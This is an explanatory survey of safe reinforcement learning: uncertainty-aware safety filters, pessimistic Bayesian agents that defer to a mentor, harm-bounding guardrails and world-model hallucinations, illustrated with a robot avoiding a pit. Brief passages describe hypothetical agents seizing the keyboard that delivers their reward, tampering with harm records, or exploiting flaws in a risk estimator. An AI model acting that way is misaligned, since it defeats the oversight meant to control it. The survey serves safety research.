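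For harder problems, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. They state that the theorems do not apply to this version. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. This version stayed within the limits throughout training, while a standard model-based method without added caution broke them in some tasks.

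In the physical test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in both the motors and the tracking cameras. Before learning began, the researchers collected 25,000 real transitions with a safe but mediocre policy. Over the next 75 episodes, the car improved on that policy and kept its average cost within the limit, while the version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. The researchers repeated the experiment three times.

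"Safe" here meant that the car lost little energy in collisions. The budget allowed light contact with the tyres, which is reasonable for a small car but would not be if the hazard were a pit. Three repetitions are also far too few to measure how often a rare failure happens. The car experiment is good evidence that the method can run on fast hardware and that checking each model works better than averaging them, but it is much weaker evidence about hazards where even one contact is unacceptable.

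### Counting unfamiliar predictions as a hazard

Sampling more models doesn't help if none of them predicts the hazard. A filter can instead block actions whose results the robot's model can't predict, without estimating how much harm they might do.

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that must avoid two forbidden areas. The car's world model was trained on images, but the data contained no trips into one of the areas. When the model predicted such a trip, it showed the car jumping out of the area to a safe place. A safety filter trained on these predictions will classify the area as safe.

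This can happen with LatentSafe, the filter that kept a robot arm from spilling sweets, because it learns to avoid labelled failures using only a world model's predictions. UNISafe (Seo et al., 2025) uses the same filter but also counts it as a failure when the robot enters a situation where the predictions are unreliable.

#### Measuring disagreement

UNISafe trains a small ensemble to predict the next internal state of the world model. Each network predicts a whole distribution, including how much chance variation to expect. The filter then measures how much more spread out the combined prediction is than the individual ones:

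D = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is a version of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes the variation that the networks model as random and leaves the disagreement between them.

Suppose two networks predict that the robot will stop at points 10 centimetres apart. If each predicts chance variation with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, their predictions barely overlap, and D is about 0.69, the maximum for two equally noisy predictions. If each predicts a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the predictions overlap much more, and D is about 0.12. If the networks agree completely, D is zero, however much noise they predict. A cruder measure, based only on the distance between the two average predictions, would be the same in the first two cases.

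#### Setting the threshold

The filter also needs a threshold ε above which disagreement counts as a hazard. UNISafe sets it with *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to control the rate of a chosen kind of error. Suppose there are 99 held-out recordings and the designers set both of the method's error rates to 5%. For each recording, the method finds the level of disagreement that only 5% of the recording's steps exceed. It then uses the 95th smallest of these 99 levels as the threshold.

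If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps will exceed this threshold. This guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar steps as familiar, which is the error that matters most for avoiding a pit. No method could guarantee a limit on that error from familiar recordings alone, because they contain no examples of unfamiliar steps.

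The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe trips and none that entered the forbidden region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With a threshold 0.3 above the calibrated value, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. With a threshold 0.3 below that value, it recognised 96% of unsafe states but only 85% of safe ones.

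On this simple task, the more refined measure of disagreement was only slightly better than the cruder one, with an average accuracy over safe and unsafe states of 94% compared with 93%. A method that only checked whether the predicted next state looked familiar had 77%. It missed errors like the jump in the earlier example, where the wrongly predicted state looks familiar.

#### Enlarging the hazard

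The final step combines both kinds of failure into one margin:

ℓ_new(z, D) = min{ ℓ(z), a · (ε − D) }

Here z is the world model's internal state, ℓ(z) is the usual margin from a known failure, and a is a positive number that puts the two quantities on a comparable scale. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold. UNISafe then computes the safety value as before, so it also avoids states from which the robot can no longer keep the disagreement within the threshold.

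Suppose nobody has ever driven on a strip of ground in front of the pit in the yard. The filter treats the strip as if the pit began there, so it makes a robot moving at 3 metres per step start braking 3 metres before the strip. An alarm that sounded only once the robot was on the strip might come too late.

### Blocks and a wooden tower

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The training data included both successful and failed attempts. The team then ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions.

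| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only (LatentSafe) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar predictions only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both, with UNISafe's measure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, with the cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter for known failures produced about half of the improvement, from 41% to 30%. Adding unfamiliar predictions produced the rest, from 30% to 20%, but it also raised the share of unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%, and the filter overruled the robot far more often.

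According to the paper's text, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but in its results the cruder measure did, at 18% to UNISafe's 20%. That difference is small enough to be chance. The cruder measure also left 28% of attempts unfinished, and an arm that never finishes has fewer opportunities to knock the top block off. Among the attempts that ended in success or failure, 25% failed with the cruder measure and about 22% with UNISafe's. UNISafe's measure is therefore better for this task, except for a designer who cares only about failures and doesn't mind if the robot often leaves the task unfinished.

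Two other methods trained the filter with general-purpose conservative learning rules and no explicit measure of unfamiliarity. They failed in 33% and 41% of attempts, so not every kind of caution produces the same gain.

The physical test used the game Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a wooden tower without making it collapse. The researchers trained the world model on 720 recordings from a robot arm, 90 of which ended in failure. A person could then use the arm to tilt and slide blocks freely, while UNISafe corrected movements that risked a collapse. LatentSafe let some of these movements through.

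For a more controlled comparison, the researchers replayed the movements from 50 attempts that had ended in collapse. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. Because every original attempt had failed, this test shows that UNISafe can prevent failures, but not how often it would block a harmless move.

One failure in five is far too many for a serious hazard, and Seo and colleagues don't present the filter as a guarantee against failure. Their statistical guarantee covers only the detector's false alarms on familiar data. They assume the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and that nothing unexpected disturbs the robot or its camera input. They also note that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar region, so the networks may agree and still miss the hazard. The filter averages over chance outcomes, so it doesn't plan for unlucky ones.

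Gentler corrections might prevent some of the unfinished attempts. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that adjusts actions smoothly and reports twice the success rate of earlier filters that switch between two policies.

### Letting the familiar region grow

UNISafe works from a fixed set of recordings, so ground that is unfamiliar at the start remains off limits. Dyna-SAuR, the 2026 method that Eisele and colleagues call "Dyna-style safety augmented" learning, lets the region grow. It starts with some real data and a definition of failure, then repeats a cycle:

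1. Train an ensemble on all the data so far.
2. Train a safety filter inside the model to avoid both failures and areas where the model is too uncertain.
3. Test the filter in the model, and keep training it until it passes.
4. Train the task policy with the filter in place, and collect new data in the real environment.

The new data make the model reliable over a wider area, so the next filter can be less strict. CAP's controller, by contrast, becomes less cautious simply because recent harm was below the limit.

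The filter divides the possible actions into two groups. If the robot controls steering and speed, for example, each action is a point on a plane, and the filter draws a straight line across it. Actions on one side are allowed. If the task policy proposes an action on the other side, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed action. Its training includes a small penalty for forbidding more actions than necessary.

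During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays in the safe, familiar region and a large penalty when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the filter's score can range from −100 to 100. Eisele and colleagues show how to convert this score into a lower bound on the expected time before the robot leaves the region. For example, a score of 80 implies an average of at least 229 steps. The bound holds only if the score is accurate, and it applies to steps in the model.

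In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and walking on two legs, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established methods for safe reinforcement learning, and performed as well or better. It needs less prior knowledge than SBSRL, which must start with a policy that is safe under every plausible version of the physics. But Dyna-SAuR has no comparable theorem about safety in the real environment. Eisele and colleagues say that safety in the model carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region it treats as familiar, and they check this by experiment.

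Gradual expansion suits hazards that give some warning, such as ground that becomes softer near the pit. If the ground stays firm until the last half metre and then crumbles, every earlier trip supports the wrong prediction that the ground ahead is firm.

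## Agents proved to avoid unprecedented harm

In theory, an agent can avoid even a hazard that nothing in its data predicts. Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that treats any unprecedented event as a possible disaster. They proved that it will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has described the danger to it. The agent needs unlimited computing power and a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for it.

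### The agent and its mentor

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which can be long enough to include every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives each one a prior weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. Keep the most probable models, in order, until their weights add up to more than a chosen share β.
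3. Find the policy with the best worst-case expected reward among those models. Call that reward the pessimistic value.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from the posterior, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world.
5. Ask the real mentor to act if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

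In the yard, the choice of route depends on the threshold β. When β is 0.75, model A's weight of 0.8 exceeds the threshold, so the agent ignores model B and takes the short route. When β is 0.9, the agent must also consider model B, and the worst case under that model makes the long route better.

A pessimistic agent without a mentor might never learn whether the short route is safe. This agent asks the mentor more often when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, and it learns from what follows. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's would from the same position, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes.

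### Why the agent respects precedent

Suppose the robot has never driven off the edge of the pit. The proof that it probably never will, unless the mentor does so first, has five steps:

1. Take the true model of the world and make a copy with one change: after the robot drives off the edge, reward is zero forever. This copy is on the agent's list, with some prior weight w.
2. Until the event happens, the copy and the true model make identical predictions. Every observation therefore changes their weights by the same factor, and no evidence can count against the copy without counting equally against the truth.
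3. Evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The inverse of the true model's weight behaves like a share price that nobody can expect to profit from, so the chance that it ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty. With at least 95% probability, then, neither the true model nor the copy ever falls below a twentieth of its prior weight before the event.
4. If the models that the agent leaves out have a total weight smaller than that, the copy must be among those it keeps.
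5. Under the copy, driving off the edge earns nothing, so its pessimistic value is zero. The agent picks something better, or asks the mentor if every option scores zero.

The same argument works for any factor, not only twenty, and gives

P(the agent is never the first to cause the event) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

The bound holds for the agent's whole lifetime. If the copy has a prior weight of 0.00001, 95% confidence requires 1 − β = 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.0000005. The agent must therefore plan for the worst case among models that cover 99.99995% of its posterior.

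The designers don't have to tell the agent which events to avoid. The argument fails only if the weight of the true model falls too far, so a single setting of β protects, with the same 95% probability, against every event whose copy has a prior weight of at least 0.00001. To choose that setting, the designers need only a rough idea of how complicated the worst events are to describe.

That requirement is harder to meet for more complex events, which need a higher β, as Cohen notes in a summary of the work. If the prior weight halves with each extra bit in a model's description, a weight of 0.00001 leaves about 17 bits, or two characters of text, to describe both the world and the event. If the description were 100 bits longer, 1 − β would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³⁷.

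Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor control the agent for a while, so that the evidence raises the true model's weight before the agent starts to act. This helps with only part of the problem, because no observation before the event can change the ratio between the true model's weight and the copy's. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.001 and the copy with 0.00001. If the mentor's control raises the true model's weight to 0.5, the copy's rises to 0.005. 1 − β can then be 500 times larger, but the copy still has only a hundredth of the true model's weight.

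### Events that chance or the mentor completes

The theorem defines an event by a history that ends in an action. This definition fits driving off the edge, which the robot does by choosing to go forward, much better than it fits slipping.

Suppose the robot takes the short route and a wheel slips. Once it is in the pit, any action it takes next completes the event "the robot has fallen", so every option has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent calls the mentor. This satisfies the theorem even though the robot has fallen, because the mentor chose the action at which the event formally happened. The copy discourages the trip, since a slip would end all future reward, but the agent weighs that loss by its probability and may accept a small risk.

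Cohen answers this by counting "taking an action that will cause a fall with probability at least p" as an event. This event happens as soon as the agent takes the action, so the theorem applies. However, checking for it requires calculating the true probability of a fall, which can take far more computation than detecting that a robot is in a pit. The event may therefore be too complex for the theorem, or its copy may have a much smaller weight.

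A similar gap arises when the mentor completes an event. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. An observer trying to work out whether the choices come from a fair coin would probably never become 99% certain of a bias if the mentor made every choice, but is sure to reach that certainty eventually with the agent involved.

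This doesn't contradict the main theorem, because the mentor can make the choice that finally convinces the observer, and probably does if the theorem covers this event and β is high enough. An agent can therefore take most of the steps toward something unprecedented, as long as the mentor takes the last one. This is harmless with coins, but a mentor who takes over a robot at the edge of a pit may have no safe action left.

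### What the proof assumes

The true model has to be on the agent's list. This is a mild assumption if the list contains every computable world, but not if the list is one a real machine could search. The list must also contain the protective copy, which limits how hard the event can be to recognise. If the models on the list run in polynomial time, for example, the event must be checkable in polynomial time too.

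The theorem does not restrict what the mentor does, so the mentor must be safe. However, the mentor doesn't have to spot danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that people might fail to recognise a long sequence of actions as disastrous even though they would never carry it out themselves. Relying on a mentor therefore has an advantage over relying on a supervisor with a veto, but the advantage is smaller if the agent hands over control in situations the mentor would never have got into.

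The version of the algorithm in the paper's appendix is infeasible to compute because it goes through every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If each step has just 400 possible combinations of action, observation and reward, there are about 10¹¹⁹⁴ futures. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past but under which the agent's plan does badly. Nobody has shown that the theorem still holds with this approximation.

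It is also unclear whether a safe agent would be useful. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's summary, noted that an agent with a high enough β might always defer to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful, arguing that an agent with β at 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern it is 99% sure of, and that people very often overlook such patterns. Their argument is plausible at 99%, but the example above required 99.99995%, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

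A lower β may be enough to prevent some failures. Suppose an agent receives its rewards through a keyboard. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the explanation that reward depends on which keys someone presses, and 0.3 to the explanation that it depends on how satisfied the operators are. If the agent trusts only the more probable explanation, it has a reason to seize the keyboard. With β at 0.7 or more, it must consider both, and the second predicts low reward for seizing the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and it depends on the second explanation having substantial weight.

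### After the first time

The proof covers only events that have never happened. Suppose the mentor once drives the robot into the pit, workers lift it out, and it goes back to earning rewards. The protective copy predicted zero reward forever after a fall, so Bayes' rule cuts its weight to zero. After that, the agent avoids the pit only if it has learned that falls lead to low reward. If the designers gave falls too high a reward, the theorem doesn't correct the mistake.

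This is a serious limitation for known hazards, many of which are known because they have happened. The theorem is most useful for disasters that nobody has seen or thought to name.

A second fall is also, strictly speaking, unprecedented, and it has its own protective copy. If that copy has half the prior weight of the first, the same β still gives 90% confidence. But the thousandth trip along the long route is unprecedented in the same sense, so an agent pessimistic enough to guard against every repeated fall would also leave many harmless repetitions to its mentor.

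### Bounding the probability of harm

Another way to use pessimism is to check each proposed action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of causing harm could be too high. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail uses the highest probability given by any theory that is still plausible. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it needs a source of information about what counts as harm. But it handles chance directly, so a possible slip on the short route counts towards the risk of setting off.

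If all observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the theory that maximises

weight × probability of harm

In the yard, model A scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and model B scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the guardrail uses model B's estimate of a 30% chance of a fall. It switches to model A's 1% once the weight on model B falls below about 3%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the chosen theory never understates the true risk. They don't say how much data is enough, and a robot's observations aren't independent draws anyway, because each depends on what the robot did before.

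For the realistic case, they rank the theories by weight and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, this never understates the true risk at any time, provided that

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

The proof uses the same share-price argument as Cohen and Hutter's. If model B is true and had a prior weight of 0.2, α must be below 0.01 for 95% confidence. The guardrail will then put the risk at 30% until model B has less than about 1% of the weight. A simpler bound, which divides the highest score by δ times the prior weight of the true theory, gives 0.06 / 0.01 = 6, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

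The guardrail can also protect the record of harm, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent respects precedent. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the guardrail keeps both if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, the false record is evidence against the first theory, even though that theory is correct.

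#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small game. In each episode, the agent faces ten slot-machine arms and can see ten on-or-off features of each. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on and appear on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists.

If the reward from any pull exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of a typical best arm, and an arm whose average reward equals the threshold explodes on half its pulls. Maximizing reward therefore conflicts with avoiding explosions. Episodes last at most 25 pulls and end early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several values of C, the highest probability of harm the guardrail allows per pull.

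| Probability of harm taken from | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no deaths when C is small, but many at C = 0.1 |
| The weighted average of all theories | No deaths when C is small and frequent deaths when it is larger, generally with less reward than the true theory gives |
| The most alarming plausible theory, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it rejects almost every arm |
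| The most alarming plausible theory, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, because it rejects few arms |

The deaths in the first row come from repeated small risks. A 10% risk of death on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of dying overall.

With α in the middle of its range, the pessimistic guardrail did about as well as the weighted average. The setup favoured the average, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. A real agent would rarely have such a good prior.

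More worryingly, with 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only when α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. At low α, the guardrail is so strict that the agent can do very little. At higher values, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. When an arm's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

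Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

- limiting how far the guardrail overestimates harm
- estimating the posterior efficiently
- finding the most alarming plausible theory quickly enough to check actions as they come up
- working with partial theories, since a complete theory of the world is too large
- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability
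- correcting for errors in the learned estimates

The last is probably the hardest. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent that proposes actions may find ones whose risk the network underestimates, just as a planner exploits errors in a world model. The proofs assume exact posteriors, so they don't cover this case.

### How often an agent has to ask

Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually stops asking for help, but no one knows when. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs, without relying on a prior or a posterior. In each of a series of situations, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving the whole series. The agent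 never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

The first result, a negative one, is that if the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over enough steps, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small patches. In each patch, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action varies between patches without any pattern, so the agent learns nothing about other patches by asking in one. Suppose there are 10,000 patches and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 patches remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, taking roughly 450,000 wrong actions. If these actions have an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, the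 agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

This is an artificial worst case. The mentor in the proof follows a rule with no structure, whereas a human driver steers around every pit for much the same reason. The theorem shows that an agent needs some assumption about its mentor or its world before it can safely stop asking, but not that a robot in an ordinary yard needs constant supervision.

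### When help can become rare

Plaut and colleagues found that two assumptions together are enough. The first is that the mentor's rule comes from a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of actions. If every rule in the class has the form "go left up to some point, then right", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule goes right at an earlier point and left at a later one. A class with a finite VC dimension is simple enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases. That condition isn't needed if the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity.

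The second assumption, *local generalisation*, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good as the right action in a similar one. The loss from reusing the action must be at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

The algorithm has three parts:

1. Use a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action, asking on a small random fraction of steps to collect data.
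2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked and the mentor took the predicted action.
3. Ask if that situation is too different from the present one. Otherwise, take the predicted action.

The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the planned number of steps grows, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help approaches zero. The agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, also approaches zero, which is a much stronger result than a falling average risk per step.

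An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing, and the 2024 paper left open whether one could also earn high rewards when mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can with a mentor's help. Without help, an agent cannot guarantee high reward. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to none, the agent cannot tell them apart, and its first choice is final. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and it again asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

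The 2025 result uses a stricter comparison with the mentor than Cohen and Hutter's. Their result about reward compares the agent and the mentor from whatever position the agent has reached, so a robot that has fallen into a pit meets the standard if it does as well as the mentor would from the bottom of the pit. The 2025 result starts both from the same position and follows each through the effects of its own actions, so the fall counts against the robot for the rest of the run.

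The price is the number of questions. If n numbers describe a situation and the run has T steps, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks falls roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constant factors, a robot whose situation can be described by one number asks on 1% of steps in a run of 100 million steps. If the description takes ten numbers, the run must have 10⁴⁴ steps for the rate to fall to 1%. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests that starting with recorded data would reduce the need to ask.

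Local generalisation can also fail near a pit. Two positions ten centimetres apart need opposite actions if the robot must start braking between them. A robot that measures similarity by position may copy "drive forward" from one to the other. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which medical risk jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They answer that a good similarity measure would put spots just under and just over that size far apart. The agent doesn't need to know how the measure works, but the measure's distances must be exactly right, so the theorem assumes that the agent can already recognise unfamiliar danger.

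A 2026 experiment suggests that this is a strong assumption. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) describes an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of to the coin. The researchers then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert to take over.

Two established ways of detecting unfamiliar situations, an ensemble and a method that draws a boundary around familiar data, did no better than asking the expert at random. Asking whenever the agent's policy gave no action a high probability worked better. Asking with a fixed probability on every step also worked better, because it brings in the expert if a level takes too long. But the fixed-probability rule works only because running to the wrong wall does no harm in CoinRun. In the yard, the expert might arrive after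 the fall.

### Declining to act

If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets an agent choose at each step between following a policy it learned earlier and abstaining for a reward of zero. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what would have happened.

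The agent knows that its policy earns a positive reward in one fully familiar situation, and that rewards change gradually with distance from it. It can therefore explore outwards, because outcomes just beyond the situations it knows can be at most slightly bad. A few trials there do little harm and let the agent learn whether to keep acting in that region. It abstains in regions where trials have gone badly and in those too unfamiliar to try. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step compared with the best possible policy approaches zero. As with asking for help, learning becomes much slower as the number of dimensions grows.

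The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from familiar, because the agent then has nowhere safe to start. Like Dyna-SAuR's gradual expansion, the method works only if the hazard gives some warning.

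## When the model misses a real hazard

The methods described so far respond when at least one candidate model predicts a danger, or when a situation looks unfamiliar. A robot can still drive into a pit when neither happens, for several reasons:

- Every model that the robot considers plausible leaves the danger out. For example, the edge of the pit crumbles under heavy robots, but all the models treat the ground as solid.
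- The robot knows exactly where the pit is but is wrong about what would take it there. For example, it may overestimate its brakes on wet ground.
- The designers never marked the danger as something to avoid. The robot predicts correctly that it will drive onto a frozen pond, but nothing in its reward or its list of hazards counts against that.

These failures need different remedies. A longer list of models might include one in which the edge crumbles, and experience can correct the robot's estimate of its brakes. Neither remedy helps with the pond, because the robot's predictions about it are already right.

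A world model can also leave out a hazard that was visible in its camera images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a model may keep everything it needs for its task and still drop a fact that matters for safety. If all the training trips used the long route, for instance, the pit never affected the reward, so a model trained only to predict reward would not need to represent it.

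### Leaving out model B

Suppose the designers of the robot in the yard never thought of model B. The robot plans with model A alone, which gives a 1% chance of a fall on the short route.

| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 9.7 | 7 | Short |
| Mean minus half the spread of outcomes | 8.2 | 7 | Short |
| Average of the worst tenth | 7 | 7 | Tie |
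| Worst plausible model | 9.7 | 7 | Short |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 9.7 | 7 | Short |

The short route also passes the 5% limit on falls, however that limit is interpreted. The one tie is a coincidence of the numbers, and the short route would be preferred if model A's estimated chance of a fall were 0.9%.

If model B is true, the robot falls on 30% of its trips and earns an average of 1 per trip instead of 7. The cautious criteria don't prevent this because they all take their probabilities from model A. Planning for the worst model on the list doesn't help when A is the only one listed, and an ensemble's networks won't disagree about the danger if none of them predicts it. The theorems about cautious Bayesian agents don't apply either, since they assume that the true model is on the list. A rule that allows only routes found in the data would still protect the robot,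 but only if nobody had driven past the pit before.

More data won't restore model B, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the models on the robot's list. Suppose the robot falls on three of its first ten trips, and workers lift it out after each fall. Under model A, the chance of three or more falls in ten trips is about one in 9,000. An engineer would conclude that model A is wrong, but the robot would still give it all of the posterior probability.

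### Why survival misleads

Even if model B is on the list, each safe trip reduces its weight. The table starts from the usual weight of 0.2 and assumes the robot takes the short route every time.

| Safe trips so far | Weight on model B | Chance of surviving that long if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 70% |
| 3 | 8% | 34% |
| 5 | 4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 3% |

A robot that hasn't fallen yet always becomes more confident, even when model B is true. One fall would raise the weight on model B from 20% to 88%, but a robot destroyed by that fall can't use the new estimate.

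The 4% is calculated correctly. If 1,000 robots worked in different yards and model B were true in 200 of them, about 34 robots would survive five trips in those yards and about 761 in the others, so about 4% of the survivors would be in a dangerous yard. All the survivors would assign model B the same 4% probability, but each of those 34 would have a 30% chance of falling on its next trip. The next trip would be fairly safe on average across all the survivors, but a company whose only yard is dangerous would still face the 30% risk.

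A pessimistic agent can be overconfident in the same way. Suppose it rates each route by its lowest score under any of the most probable models that together cover 95% of the weight. After four safe trips by other robots, model A has about 94% of the weight, so the agent still has to consider model B. After the fifth, model A has about 96%, so the agent drops model B and the short route's score rises from 1 to 9.7.

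The problem is worse if falls leave no record. Suppose each robot uploads its data only when it gets back. Every upload then comes from a safe trip, whichever model is true, so uploads give no information about the chance of a fall and shouldn't change the weights. A learner that treats them as an ordinary sample will cut the weight on model B from 20% to about 0.02% after 20 uploads. The useful evidence is the number of robots that never came back, which someone has to add to the data separately.

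### When a world model predicts an escape

World models can miss a hazard by predicting something that could never happen, like the car jumping clear of a forbidden area in the example from Seo and colleagues. Researchers call such predictions *hallucinations*, meaning that they look plausible but differ from what would really happen.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied hallucinations in a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 simulated control tasks. They traced the hallucinations to different stages of the model and proposed three warning signs that need no labels or extra training.

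| Stage | Typical hallucination | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the image | An unfamiliar maze comes back with the walls of a maze from the training data | Turning the predicted state into an image and encoding it again gives a different state |
| Predicting the effect of an action | The prediction barely changes when the action does | The prediction keeps shifting while the model refines it |
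| Predicting many steps ahead | The ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point | Predictions that start from different random noise disagree |

An error in the first stage makes a pit especially hard to avoid. If the model encodes a new yard that has a pit as the most similar yard from its training data, and that yard had no pit, every later prediction will leave out the pit.

Hansen and Wang tested the warning signs on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each sign had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the model's prediction error, after adjusting for how much movement the scene contained. This is strong evidence that the signs can rank predictions by reliability. But the sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, and even with a correlation of 0.80, some badly wrong predictions could show no warning. One such prediction is enough for an agent to fall into a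 pit.

They argue that hallucination comes mainly from a shortage of the right data. Sampling all training tasks equally, so that the longest recordings didn't dominate, slightly reduced all three warning signs. They also collected 50 new recordings for each of ten unseen tasks and retrained the model. Before retraining, a planner using the model with equal sampling scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.23, while adding recordings by experts or human players raised it to 0.36. These scores are averages over only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but they are consistent with the argument that the kind of data matters.

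One planner collected recordings by looking for its own model's weak spots. It simulated many plans, picked the one with the strongest warning sign, and carried it out. This raised the score to 0.33 without any expert help. The method is a good way to correct the model in a simulator, but in the yard it would send the robot wherever the model's predictions were least reliable, which might well be the edge of the pit. It can therefore prevent hallucinations about a hazard only if someone can collect the missing data safely. Hansen and Wang also say they don't know whether their results carry over to larger models or real robots.

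In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a more troubling pattern in the type of world model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of learning systems. They trained it on four simulated movement tasks and compared its 50-step predictions with the simulator. When a prediction began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's members disagreed at first, as they should. Within a few steps, the predictions drifted back towards familiar states and the disagreement faded, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. When a prediction began in a familiar state, disagreement stayed low throughout, even though the error also grew.

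The drift also made the model systematically overestimate future rewards, because a trained policy spends most of its time doing well and so the familiar states tend to have high rewards. In the yard, a model like this might start to predict a slide towards the pit and then, a few steps later, predict the robot driving normally on firm ground.

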